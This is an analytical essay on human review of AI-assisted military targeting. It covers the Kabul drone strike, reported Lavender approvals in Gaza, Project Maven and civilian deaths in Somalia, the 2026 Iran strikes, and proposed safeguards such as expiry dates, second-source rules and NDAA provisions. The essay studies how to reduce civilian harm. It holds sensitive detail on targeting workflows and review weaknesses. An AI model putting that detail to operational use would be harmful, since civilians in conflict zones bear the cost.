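If staff propose 1,000 targets, 5% of them are wrong, and reviewers catch 90% of the wrong ones, five wrong targets are approved. If software helps the staff propose 5,000 targets and both rates stay the same, 25 wrong targets are approved. If the reviewers also have to hurry and catch only 80%, the number rises to 50, which is ten times the original number of errors from five times as many targets.

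A rule that limits only the error rate would not stop the number of errors from growing with the number of targets. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), a survey of Senate bills, reports that Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would require proof that AI systems used in applying force make errors no more often than trained human operators. If a system only just met that standard and a command used it to attack ten times as many targets, ten times as many errors would get through review unless the review improved.

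### Errors that look like real targets

The missile-launcher detector in the earlier example produced 1,089 reports, of which 90 were correct and 999 were false. Suppose a reviewer looks at every report, accepts 95% of the real launchers and rejects 95% of the false ones. These rates, like the others in this example, are illustrative. The reviewer approves about 135 targets. About 50 of them, or 37%, are false, down from 92% before the review.

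That calculation assumes that every false report contains something a careful person could notice. Suppose instead that 40% of them, about 400, look exactly like real launchers in everything the reviewer sees, perhaps because they are decoys or lorries under netting. The reviewer accepts these at the same 95% rate as real launchers, so 380 pass. Another 30 of the remaining 599 false reports pass too, so about 410 of the 495 approvals, or 83%, are false.

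The reviewer is as careful as before but now catches 59% of errors, down from 95%. A supervisor who had tested the reviewer only on vehicles that people can tell apart would still expect 95%.

A second reviewer helps a great deal if people can tell the vehicles apart, but very little if they can't. The table assumes that both reviewers are equally skilled and see the same screen, that their slips are unrelated, and that the second checks only what the first approved.

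| | Approved | False among them | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| All false reports distinguishable, one reviewer | 135 | 50 | 37% |
| All false reports distinguishable, two reviewers | 84 | 2 or 3 | 3% |
| 40% indistinguishable, one reviewer | 495 | 410 | 83% |
| 40% indistinguishable, two reviewers | 443 | 362 | 82% |

Nobody has published the true share of errors that are indistinguishable in this way, and it must vary with the target and the sensor. When that share is large, adding approvers catches few additional errors unless one of them has other information.

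Evidence can be duplicated in the same way as reviewers. If three independent informants are each wrong 20% of the time, all three will be wrong 0.8% of the time. If one such informant's report reaches the file through three agencies, all three versions will be wrong 20% of the time. The approver may see "three reports" in both cases. The circular review before the Belgrade bombing had the same weakness.

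### What the approver can see

The table compares the four kinds of targeting error with what an approver normally sees, which is a short target entry with coordinates and perhaps an image. An approver who recognises a gap in the middle column can ask for another source. Another source could also expose the errors in the last column, but nothing on the screen gives the approver a reason to ask for one.

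| Kind of error | May be visible on the screen | Needs another source | No sign on the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong identity | The image contradicts the label, such as a bus labelled as a launcher | Who is driving a vehicle, or what people do in a building | A civilian object that matches the target in every displayed detail |
| Wrong place | The point lies in an open field or on friendly troops | Whether the coordinates belong to the building in the original report | Swapped digits that lead to another plausible building |
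| Out of date | An old date beside the image, if the screen shows one | What the site is used for now | A change since the last observation, when the screen shows only the date of the last review |
| Pictures that disagree between units | A warning that two tracks or records conflict, if software compares them | What the other unit's display shows | A correction that never arrived |

Much of the first column depends on the screen's design. An approver can notice an old image only if the screen shows its date, and a conflict between two headquarters only if somebody has connected their systems. Extra time helps mainly with the first column. An approver with another ten minutes may notice the bus, but can learn who is driving a car only by asking someone who knows.

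### Kabul, 29 August 2021

The cell in Qatar that ordered the drone strike in Kabul was watching live video, which is more than most approvers get, and had followed a white Toyota Corolla for eight hours. Three days earlier, an attack at the city's airport had killed 13 Americans, and the cell believed the car's driver was about to carry out another. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was an aid worker. The strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

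Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he found that they had believed they were attacking an imminent threat, and that they had broken no law. Janes reports that he saw no reason to question the intelligence itself. He thought the cell had probably gone wrong in connecting the intelligence with a particular house and car.

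Once the cell had made that connection, ordinary events seemed to confirm it. Ahmadi stopped at a place that analysts associated with Islamic State. Someone handed over a computer bag, and the airport bomber had used one too. When Ahmadi loaded water containers into the car, the military mistook them for explosives. Said called this confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes.

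A hypothetical calculation shows how little such evidence may add. Suppose analysts see three ambiguous acts, each twice as likely from a bomber as from an ordinary driver. Together the acts multiply the odds by eight. If the analysts first thought there was a 50% chance that the car was the bomber's, they end at 89%. If they started at 1%, the same acts would bring them only to about 7.5%. The analysts' confidence therefore came mostly from the supposed link to the house, which the video did little to test. Everyone who accepted the link would have reached a similar figure, so their agreement was weak evidence that they were right.

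When Said studied the footage without the pressure of the moment, he found one clue that people could have caught, physical evidence of a child at the compound two minutes before the launch. Support teams who operated the surveillance platforms could add context only through a secure chat. A doubt typed there would have been easy to miss, especially since, as Said described, the cell was following several threats and vehicles at once.

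Analysts saw more after the explosion. Common Dreams, quoting The New York Times, says they reported possible civilian deaths within minutes and within three hours had assessed that at least three children had died. JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023) says the Times obtained 66 partly redacted pages of a Central Command investigation through a lawsuit.

Said's published account explains the mistake by people's inferences and does not mention an AI recommendation. Software may still have played a part in the surveillance. According to an article in Just Security, Maven and similar systems in Afghanistan could search video for activity that resembled earlier car-bomb attacks.

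He recommended a procedure against confirmation bias, better sharing of information within the cell and with its supporting teams, and a better assessment of whether civilians were present. He limited these recommendations to urgent defensive strikes in cities, because analysts gather information for days before a typical counterterrorism strike. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* finds this scope too narrow and argues that his own account raises doubts about the methods of the whole drone programme. The criticism is reasonable, because longer surveillance helps only if some of it tests the original link. If analysts never question that link, more days of video may just give them more harmless objects, such as computer bags, to misread as evidence.

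### Lavender and the 20-second review

Accounts of Israel's war in Gaza describe approvals at a much higher volume. Abraham's *‘Lavender’*, an April 2024 investigation for the Israeli sister publications +972 and Local Call, draws on interviews with anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. It describes a system, called Lavender, that marked people as suspected militants. According to Nover's *Israel’s lethal AI*, Lavender identified 37,000 potential targets.

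According to a passage quoted in Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists without thoroughly checking the reasons for the machine's choices or the raw intelligence. One officer said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp", and reported normally spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the person was male. According to the article, the army knew that about 10% of the marks were errors and that some people on the list had only a loose connection to a militant group.

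If the 10% rate held for the whole list, Lavender had wrongly marked 3,700 people. Checking a target's sex can catch a wrongly marked woman but not a wrongly marked man. If, for illustration, one in ten of the wrongly marked people were women, a perfect check would remove 370 people and leave 3,330. The 10% also depends on what the army counted as an error. If it had broadened its definition of a militant, the measured rate would have fallen without any improvement in the software.

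The length of the list does not fully explain such short reviews. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Twenty officers spending ten minutes on each name would need about 39 eight-hour days, and they would not have to finish the list before the first strike. The extra time would help only if they spent it on the intelligence behind the mark.

The Conversation describes two related systems: Habsora, which reportedly proposes buildings to bomb, and Where's Daddy?, which reportedly alerts the military when someone marked by Lavender returns home, often to a family. Abraham's sources said that hours could pass between an alert and a strike, and that some bombs hit houses the target had already left. In those cases even a correct identification would not have helped, because the location was out of date. If a person has a 10% chance of leaving in any hour,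 there is a 47% chance that he has left within six hours, though his family may well still be there. Checking his location again just before the strike could catch this error, but a longer review of his file could not.

The Israeli military disputes this account of the human role. It confirmed that intelligence officers use AI but said the output is only advisory and people make the key targeting decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). Its spokesperson also told Abraham that an analyst must examine each target independently.

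Part of this reply is compatible with the allegation, since an officer who approves a name after 20 seconds has still made a decision. The disagreement is about whether officers carried out the independent examination. The evidence that they often did not is serious because the officers described their own conduct, but they are a small group whom outsiders can't identify. The Guardian published similar claims, but Fortune (2024) notes that +972 had shared its sources' accounts with that newspaper, so the Guardian story does not independently confirm +972's. The experiments in which Israeli personnel preferred human recommendations suggest that deference to software is not universal, but they do not show how officers behave when a command has approved the list in advance and wants quick results.

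### A thousand targets in 24 hours

The opening of the 2026 war with Iran has prompted a misleading estimate that a command striking 1,000 targets in 24 hours had only 86 seconds to review each. Many people work in parallel, and they had prepared many of the targets before the first day. According to Albergotti, human reviewers also checked targets again in the day or two before a strike.

The average review time per target is the reviewers' total hours divided by the number of targets. If 50 people each spent ten hours reviewing 1,000 targets, the average would be 30 minutes. If 800 of the targets needed only a ten-minute recheck, the other 200 could have almost two hours each. With five reviewers, the average would be three minutes. The military has not published the number of reviewers, their hours or the share of targets prepared in advance, so all of these scenarios are consistent with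 the public total.

Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) quotes Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, comparing the war with the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He said that planning for about 1,000 targets took 50 to 100 people six months in 2003, and that in 2026 one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. If that person worked 12 hours every day, each target took about five minutes on average.

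Sankar was promoting his company's product, and he didn't say what the work included. It may have covered assembling the plan but not the intelligence work, legal review or checks by other staff. Still, his remark shows that "prepared in advance" can mean anything from months of analysis to a few minutes of assembly.

Preparation before a war also explains fewer of the strikes as the war goes on. Just Security cites a sworn Pentagon declaration that American forces used more than 2,000 munitions on 2,000 targets within 96 hours. The Trump administration put the total at 11,000 targets by about the 32nd day. If the 2,000 includes every target struck in those 96 hours, American forces struck roughly 320 targets a day over the following four weeks. Some of those must have been launchers, vehicles or repaired sites that staff could not have prepared as targets before the war.

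Even a generous average would not show that the reviews were good enough, because the record in the Minab case lacked the decisive information.

Witnesses made a similar point about nominal control in September 2026, when they told Congress that human approval may not be enough (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Just Security found that nearly all the Senate proposals require some form of human control but don't settle how much time, information and independence an operator needs.

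### Civilian harm in Somalia before and after Maven

Few analyses have tried to compare civilian harm before and after a force began using AI. On 18 November 2026, The Intercept and Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, jointly published one on Somalia by the journalist Namir Shabibi. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) writes that Project Maven's software reached Baledogle airbase in December 2017, a date taken from Katrina Manson's book on the project. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the counts for the two years on either side of that date. The deaths per strike and the ratios in the table are calculated from those counts.

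| | Two years before | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | about 1.4 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the extra strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths and the higher rate for about 19. The evidence for a higher rate is weaker. One strike in seven is about nine of the 64, and one in five is about 31 of the 153. If the true rate had not changed, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four. A few especially deadly strikes could also shift the average number of deaths per strike.

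The strike rules had also changed in March 2017, when President Trump signed a directive that declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" and gave commanders more freedom to attack, according to The War Horse. Donald Bolduc, who commanded US special operations forces in Africa until that June, said the earlier standard of near certainty had required more evidence, including informants, video and intercepted communications. In The Intercept's *U.S. Airstrikes Are Killing Civilians in Somalia* (2019), he said he understood that forces could now treat people as lawful targets based on their age, sex, location and proximity to the insurgent group al-Shabaab. Africa Command said this was not an accurate summary of its standards but refused to give details.

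An unnamed American analyst quoted in The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter* described a similar loosening from the inside. The analyst said that a strike in Afghanistan normally had to pass five checks, such as the absence of civilians, but that strikes in Africa had to pass fewer, with "almost no quality control" on the vetting. Bot Mutiny, citing The Intercept, adds that officers lower in the chain of command gained the power to approve strikes and that the military used more private contractors.

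These changes could explain both the greater number of strikes and the greater harm per strike, even if the software had no effect. They also began about eight months before Maven arrived, so part of the "before" period already fell under the looser rules. On 12 November 2017, a strike killed three men. Amnesty International identified them, from 18 consistent testimonies, as farmers sleeping near their fields. Africa Command said they were al-Shabaab members and were not asleep. If Amnesty is right, such errors were already happening under the looser rules before Maven arrived. A better test would compare those eight months with the period after Maven, though they may have had too few strikes to give a clear result.

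The counts are also uncertain. Airwars relies largely on local reports, and New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that strikes are hard to attribute to the United States because several forces operate in Somalia. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths in the whole campaign since 2007, from incidents that Airwars graded as fairly reported or that the United States confirmed. The two minimums in the November analysis add up to 104, more than the lower end of that range, although they cover only four years, so the analysis must have included less certain incidents or used revised data. The official American count is five deaths, which is weak evidence of low harm if nobody interviews witnesses. Amnesty's researcher told The Intercept that, as far as his group could tell, Africa Command does not investigate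 on the ground.

The largest gap is that the public does not know which strikes used Maven. That information is classified, and some records may not exist. In February 2024, an American strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. When Airwars (2026) asked about it, a spokesperson claimed that the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes, although a senior official had said at the time that the strikes used AI targeting.

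Shabibi also describes a case in which the software's role is clearer. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review, according to *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026). The men might not have been attacked if Maven had also missed the vehicle. If Barakat's account is true, Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, and people then wrongly decided that it was hostile.

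Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is fair, but the Somali figures don't show that Maven increased harm either, and The Intercept acknowledges that other factors contributed. The rise in strikes is consistent with Maven's purpose of finding more targets faster, though looser rules would have had the same effect. The software used in Somalia was also an early version, introduced there while Google was still a partner. Palantir took over only after Google withdrew in 2018, so the comparison is weak evidence about the platform used against Iran.

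### The case that AI can reduce harm

AI could also lower the error rate in the formula at the start of this section by identifying objects better, or it could warn reviewers about things they had missed, which would raise the share of errors caught. CNA, an American defence research organisation, makes this case in detail in its 2022 study *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*. The researchers drew on thousands of incidents in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen, worked out how each kind of harm came about, and matched the causes with existing AI techniques.

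One cause was misassociation. In an example from *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, a pilot linked a reported threat to the wrong location and attacked civilians and friendly forces there. The Kabul cell made a similar mistake about a house and a car. If the original report gave a precise location, software could compare it with the planned aim point and warn the crew when they differ. The study identifies opportunities to reduce harm but does not measure lives saved in combat.

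In a related argument about Minab, Lawfare places the fault in the Pentagon's process for selecting targets and says the military already has the tools to use AI responsibly and reduce civilian harm. That is plausible, but the benefit then depends on what commanders ask the software to do. Inside Story, reviewing Manson's book, finds that Maven's founders mainly wanted to prevent soldiers' deaths and seem to have given little attention to civilian casualties. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, the second Trump administration has sought to close the Pentagon's centre for civilian protection, although Congress requires it by law.

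Palantir told The Intercept and Airwars that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. Whether more accurate software protects civilians depends partly on what commanders would have done without it. If they would have attacked the same targets with poorer information, every error avoided is a gain. If the software leads them to attack more targets, the error rate has to fall enough to offset the extra strikes. With 2.4 times as many strikes, as in Somalia, the rate would have to fall by 58% just to keep the number of mistaken strikes level, and with ten times as many it would have to fall by 90%.

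## Safeguards that add an independent check

When false targets look real, a second reviewer who sees the same screen as the first catches few extra errors. An independent check can catch them because it uses information that the original claim was not based on, such as a new photograph or a map that somebody else drew. Such checks take time, and hurried staff can carry out nearly all of them in ways that do nothing to help catch errors.

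### Expiry dates and fresh images

An expiry date would stop planners from using a target record once a set period had passed since anyone last observed the site. If the period ran from the last review instead, the officials who reviewed the Minab building several times after 2019 could have renewed its record each time without a new image.

The table still assumes that 1% of sites change use each year. It also assumes that analysts observe each site again when its record expires, and that the new observation always reveals any change.

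| Records expire after | New observations a year, for 1,000 records | Wrong records at a typical moment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1,000 | 5 |
| 2 years | 500 | 10 |
| 5 years | 200 | 25 |
| 10 years | 100 | 49 |

A command could set a short review period for buildings in a growing town and a long one for missile silos. Reviews are hardest for a force that has neglected its records, as American agencies found when they spent more than a year updating their North Korean targets.

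Checking a new image of each site just before approval takes much less work. If an analyst needs 15 minutes to compare old and new images of a site, 1,000 targets take 250 hours, or one ten-hour day for 25 analysts. They may also have to wait for a satellite and a clear sky. A recent image might have exposed the error at Minab, but it would not reveal that a building's use had changed if the outside looked the same.

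An expiry date becomes a formality if commanders waive it in bulk. They will be most tempted to do so just before a campaign, when hundreds of records may have lapsed. The fresh image can also fail as a check, in a way that is harder to notice. An analyst who receives it with the label "naval facility" may look for a naval base and find one, as could have happened at Minab, where the base was still next door. Supervisors could hide the label until the analyst has written down what the new image shows, which would add a minute or two per site.

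### The age and origin of each fact

A targeting display could show, beside each fact, when someone last observed it and where it came from. An approver looking at the Minab entry might then have seen a military label older than the school's walls and an image about seven years old. Dates and sources give the approver a reason to ask for another source, although they do not prove that a fact is wrong. The approver could also see that three agencies' reports all came from one informant, or that one headquarters has a newer position than another.

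The evidence for this is indirect. An earlier experiment found that people used a combat identification device more sensibly when they knew how reliable it was, but no published test seems to have measured the effect of including dates in target records.

An approver can read a date in seconds. Most of the work falls to engineers, who have to preserve the date through every transfer between systems. If a program stamps each copied record with the date it was copied, a fact from 2012 can look new. The Pentagon's April doctrine, as the Los Angeles Times quotes it, calls for "standardized representations of target intelligence and data" across all targeting organisations and discourages reliance on local databases. A standard format could preserve dates and origins if its designers included fields for them.

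If each of 900 records in 1,000 carries a warning that its data is old, reviewers will learn to click past the warning. The display should also list the checks that nobody has run, so that reviewers do not assume the software has run them.

### Comparison with maps and public data

Software can search public maps, business directories and websites for a school, clinic or embassy at or near each aim point. This can expose an out-of-date record, a misidentified target, or coordinates that fall on a neighbouring building. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automated check against sites such as Google Maps might flag anomalies for a person to examine. The Pentagon introduced a similar project in late June 2026 using AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

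The Minab school had a website and appeared in business listings, so this check had a good chance of finding it. No published trial shows how well the method works across a whole target list, but a hypothetical example shows how much work it might take. Suppose that seven of 1,000 proposed targets are now schools, clinics or housing, and that public data identifies five of them. Another 150 targets are lawful but have a school or clinic within 100 metres. The software would flag all 155 sites, and at ten minutes each, one person would need about 26 hours to review them. Three people could finish in a long day and find five protected places that the military's own records had missed.

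Only about 3% of those flags would reveal a wrong target. A reviewer who has dismissed 40 in a row may dismiss the next one without opening the map. Reviewers may also make the opposite mistake and treat an unflagged site as cleared, although public maps omit many rural schools and can themselves be years old. An enemy could also list a barracks as a clinic. Reviewers should therefore treat a match as a reason to look for more evidence, not as proof.

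### Maven's new re-review functions

After the Minab strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a proposed target. An unnamed person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the functions check for factors that would disqualify a target and for "inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review may have missed". The person said the functions had already caught some anomalies.

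This evidence is encouraging but slight, because it comes from one source, who did not say how many targets the functions searched, how many errors they found or how many false warnings they raised. It is also unclear which data the functions can reach. If they reread only the file that produced the target, they can find contradictions inside it, but they will pass a file that is wrong throughout. In the Minab case, the analyst's 2019 note was in a tool with no link to the official database. A program would have needed access to both to compare them, and could then have found the conflict in seconds.

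Testers could measure such a function by putting 50 outdated records into a list of 1,000 and counting how many it flags, along with how many correct records it flags by mistake. They would need to include several kinds of error, because software tuned to find missing walls and playgrounds might miss a changed street address.

The main risk is that people check less because they assume the software has checked for them. Officials say this happened before Minab, even though the software had no such checking function. A real one would make the assumption more natural. Since Palantir disclaims responsibility for finding faults in the intelligence, someone also has to decide who is responsible for errors that the new functions miss.

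### A second source not produced by AI

In July 2026 Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Tom Barrett, a Republican, proposed a bill on human oversight of AI weapons, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (2026) would require the Pentagon to identify each person responsible for authorising, supervising and ending a use of force that involves an autonomous weapon or an "artificial intelligence-enabled system". For five years after enactment, a commander or operator would have to verify each of the system's targets with "a secondary source or data that is not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence".

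This wording addresses one danger, that software generates a false target and other software confirms it. If a language model generated a fake intercepted call, an officer who had to find a human report or an original recording would probably discover that the call never happened.

The rule would do much less about an old record. Suppose it had been in force in February 2026 and Maven had proposed the Minab site. An officer looks for a source that AI did not exclusively generate and opens the official target record, which a human analyst wrote years earlier from photographs and reports. The record meets the requirement and lists a military facility, so the officer has complied with the law and the strike goes ahead. The bill sets no limit on the second source's age and does not require it to be independent of the first, so the record may even be where Maven got the target.

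The rule may also be a weak check on automated target recognition. A satellite photograph is not AI-generated, so if a detector marked a water tanker as a launcher, an operator could satisfy the rule by looking at the same photograph. "Not exclusively" is also easy to meet, since a machine-written summary might pass if an officer had added a sentence. Lawyers could argue that the phrase limits only "data" and that any "secondary source" will do.

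The Pentagon could write procedures stricter than the minimum, and a conscientious officer could choose a new image over the old file. But a rule aimed at cases like Minab would have to require an observation that did not contribute to the proposal and is recent enough for the type of target. That check might take an hour for a building near a satellite's path and much longer for a person indoors, while a check under the present wording could take seconds.

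The bill exempts missile defence and other systems that intercept weapons used against American forces. A cruiser crew firing at what it believes is an incoming missile would therefore probably not need a second source, even though USS Gettysburg shot down a friendly jet in this situation. The exemption is reasonable, because a crew with less than two minutes can't search for documents. The reason for ending the verification requirement after five years is less clear. Better AI, which the sponsors may expect by then, would not bring the military's own records up to date.

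A minor provision in the bill could prove useful. It would require the defence secretary to report within a year how far the new procedures had "prevented or delayed" the use of force. This would give outsiders some official evidence of how much verification hinders operations. To judge whether verification was worth the lost and delayed strikes, they would also need to know how many of the prevented strikes would have hit civilians, but the bill does not require the report to include this.

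### Civilian-environment teams and Instruction 3000.17

Specialists in the civilian environment can find a school that is missing from the no-strike list because they start from maps and local knowledge rather than the target record. They may also reduce harm even when everyone still believes the target's label. The Minab missiles struck on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. A planner who knew only that children gathered somewhere near the base would have had a reason to propose striking at another hour.

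Such reviews are slow. If each takes two hours, a specialist working ten hours a day can finish five, so a team of ten would need 20 days to review 1,000 targets. The one person left at Central Command would need 200 days. The evidence that reviews prevent deaths comes mostly from studies of past strikes, and the Los Angeles Times reports that it is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the Minab site. Teams can also have no influence on strikes if commanders consult them only on general background or show them the target list after approving it. The staff can then still claim to have considered civilians.

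The US policy is Department of Defense Instruction 3000.17, *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response*, which was issued in December 2023 and grew out of an action plan that followed the Kabul strike. It directs commands to consider civilians when they plan, guard against mistaken identification, and assess and respond to reports of harm. It does not require a specialist to review every strike, so planners could leave the team out of the Minab planning, contrary to custom, without breaking a rule.

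By the summer of 2026, according to Just Security, the legal and policy framework was intact "on paper" but its resources had drastically diminished. Two other developments in 2026 suggest that the military still pays some attention to civilian harm, though neither replaces the nine people Central Command's team had lost. The April targeting doctrine has an updated section that directs commands to set guidance on civilian injuries and to consider criteria for positive identification. A Joint Staff spokesperson called it a "key update". In October, Central Command held a symposium on reducing civilian harm at its Tampa headquarters, with technical experts and some allies, according to The Straits Times.

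### A reviewer who argues against the target

Some errors, as in the Kabul strike, come from reasoning that everyone in the room has accepted. A commander could assign one person to assume that the target is innocent, work out what evidence would then exist, and ask the sensor crews to look for it. This check is most useful against mistaken identity and least useful when no more information can be found.

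In the earlier calculation, three ambiguous acts raised the analysts' belief that the car was the bomber's from 50% to 89%. Suppose the dissenting reviewer then has somebody check who owns the house, and the answer is ten times as likely if the driver is an ordinary person as if he is the bomber. The belief drops from 89% to 44%. A fourth ambiguous act would have raised it to 94%.

After the Kabul strike, the inspector general called for a procedure against confirmation bias, which supports using an independent reviewer in principle. Trials comparing targeting staff with and without such a reviewer are hard to find. Each cell would need one more person, and the delay would depend on the question. If there is someone to call about a house, the call may take ten minutes.

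Appointing a dissenter can easily become a ritual. If the role always goes to a junior officer who reads the same file and raises the same objection each time, colleagues will stop listening. A command could count how many objections led someone to make a new observation. If none did, either the targets happened to be unusually clear-cut or the dissenter has no influence.

### Authority to stop a strike

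Late information is useful only if someone can act on it. At Kunduz, 19 minutes passed between the hospital's first call to the task force and the gunship's last shots. Additional Protocol I requires states that have joined it to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. To do this, a force must decide in advance who may call a halt, which radio circuit they will use, and whether the crew must obey before anyone has confirmed the reason.

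This safeguard can limit any of the four kinds of error, but only after somebody has noticed one. Its only drawback is that using it may mean losing the target. There is often more time to use it than people suppose. A cruise missile flying at 880 kilometres an hour takes 45 minutes to cover 660 kilometres, and crews can redirect recent versions of the Tomahawk in flight. In practice, the authority fails when using it seems disloyal or risky for a career, or when its holder sees nothing that could prompt a doubt.

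NATO's red card builds a veto into the chain of approval by letting a country refuse a target. In June 2015 Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, and the explosives inside destroyed much of the surrounding district and killed dozens of civilians. The Dutch could have refused the target, but a Dutch commission of inquiry concluded in January 2025 that they had depended heavily on their partners' information, mainly American, and knew too little about the people living nearby. The target's identity was correct, but the estimate of the danger was badly wrong. A second country's approval is therefore a much stronger check if that country has its own intelligence. Neither the red card nor the proposed American rule requiring another source guarantees a new observation.

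### Logs

A log can't prevent the strike it records, but it can help trace an error to its source and find the same error in other records before the next strike. Because a record that an officer clicked "approve" at a certain time doesn't show what the decision was based on, the log also has to preserve what the approver saw, including the version of the target record, the date of each image, the software's settings and any warning that someone dismissed.

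Recordings have corrected false accounts, as when data from USS Vincennes showed that the airliner was climbing, not descending. The American military does not always keep the records it would need to check accounts of how it used AI. Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* notes that the United States may not be recording its use of AI in individual strikes, which would explain why Central Command could not answer Airwars' question about Iraq.

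Automatic logging takes almost none of an approver's time, but someone has to read the logs afterwards. Reviewing records after the fact can be slow, as the aftermath of Minab shows. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, 2026) cites a US official who said Central Command needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. If each change to the record had left a dated entry, investigators could have traced much of that history quickly. More urgently, staff could have searched the unconnected tool for notes on every other Iranian target without waiting for anyone to assign blame.

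### The 2027 defence bill

Congress may turn some of these measures into law through the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027, the annual defence policy bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 in June 2026 to approve its version, which includes an amendment by Senator Mark Kelly on "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force, according to Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026).

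The Senate text covers both autonomous weapons and AI used in targeting. Just Security reports that commanders and operators would have to be able to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate" the use of force and to understand the context in which the system operates. Staff would train to question and override its output. The Pentagon would test systems in realistic conditions and keep a repository of failures. These provisions would strengthen the authority to stop a strike and the use of logs. But an officer who understood the software and had full power to stop it could still have only an old record on which to base the decision.

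The House version includes a programme for reporting AI incidents. It would also order the Pentagon to extend its policy on autonomy in weapons to AI that is "intended to support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force. That would end most of the doubt about whether the policy covers software like Maven. The Pentagon would have to add requirements on human responsibility, testing and traceability, but it would write them itself.

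According to Just Security, neither version contains the second-source rule from the Human Authority bill, and the Senate proposals do not systematically require an assessment of civilian harm before the Pentagon deploys an AI system. They also set no limits on pace. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi, told Small Wars Journal that Congress needs to be more specific if oversight is to be "meaningful rather than ceremonial". He also noted that the executive branch can quietly revise a directive, which is the best argument for putting even imperfect wording into law.

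The bill's future is uncertain for reasons that have little to do with AI. Senate Democrats blocked it on 14 July over the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). The House passed its own version later that month by 216 to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). In mid-October negotiators were working on a common text. After Democrats won both chambers of the next Congress in the November elections, The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) forecast a complicated path for the bill. Its contents were still unsettled in early December, when Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described doubts about another provision, on a new command for autonomous warfare.

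### The cost of delay

Officers have a serious reason to object to more checks, because a mobile missile launcher may drive away or fire while someone looks for a second source, and the missile may then kill people in a city. Suppose half of all launchers leave within 20 minutes of detection. Staff now take ten minutes to approve an attack, and a new check would add ten more. Of 100 proposed targets, 90 are launchers and ten are civilian lorries. About 64 launchers are still there at approval without the check, but only 45 with it. If the check prevents wrong attacks on five of the lorries, the command also loses 19 launchers. A commander might reasonably reject the check, depending on what the launchers would hit and who is near them.

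The same check on 100 barracks would let no building escape. Even for launchers, the loss shrinks if the check takes place while an aircraft is flying towards the target. Tiered review uses these differences, giving most scrutiny to targets that can wait. A force might arrange it like this:

| Target | Before the attack | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, prepared in advance | Recent image, comparison with public data, civilian-environment review | Ordinary damage assessment |
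| Moving, not about to attack | A second sensor or a human report, automatic no-strike check on the current position, someone to argue against the target | Early review of the video |
| About to attack, or attacking | Automatic comparison with friendly and protected positions | Full review as soon as possible |

Minab belonged in the top row because the building could not move and Washington chose the day of the attack. Staff can do most checks in peacetime and later update only what has changed, since a late order to strike may leave no time for a thousand checks. The writer Kevin Baker, quoted in Small Wars Journal, blamed both those who failed to update the database and those who "built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal". If software has cut list preparation from hours to minutes, a command can use some of the saved time to get new images and still be faster than before.

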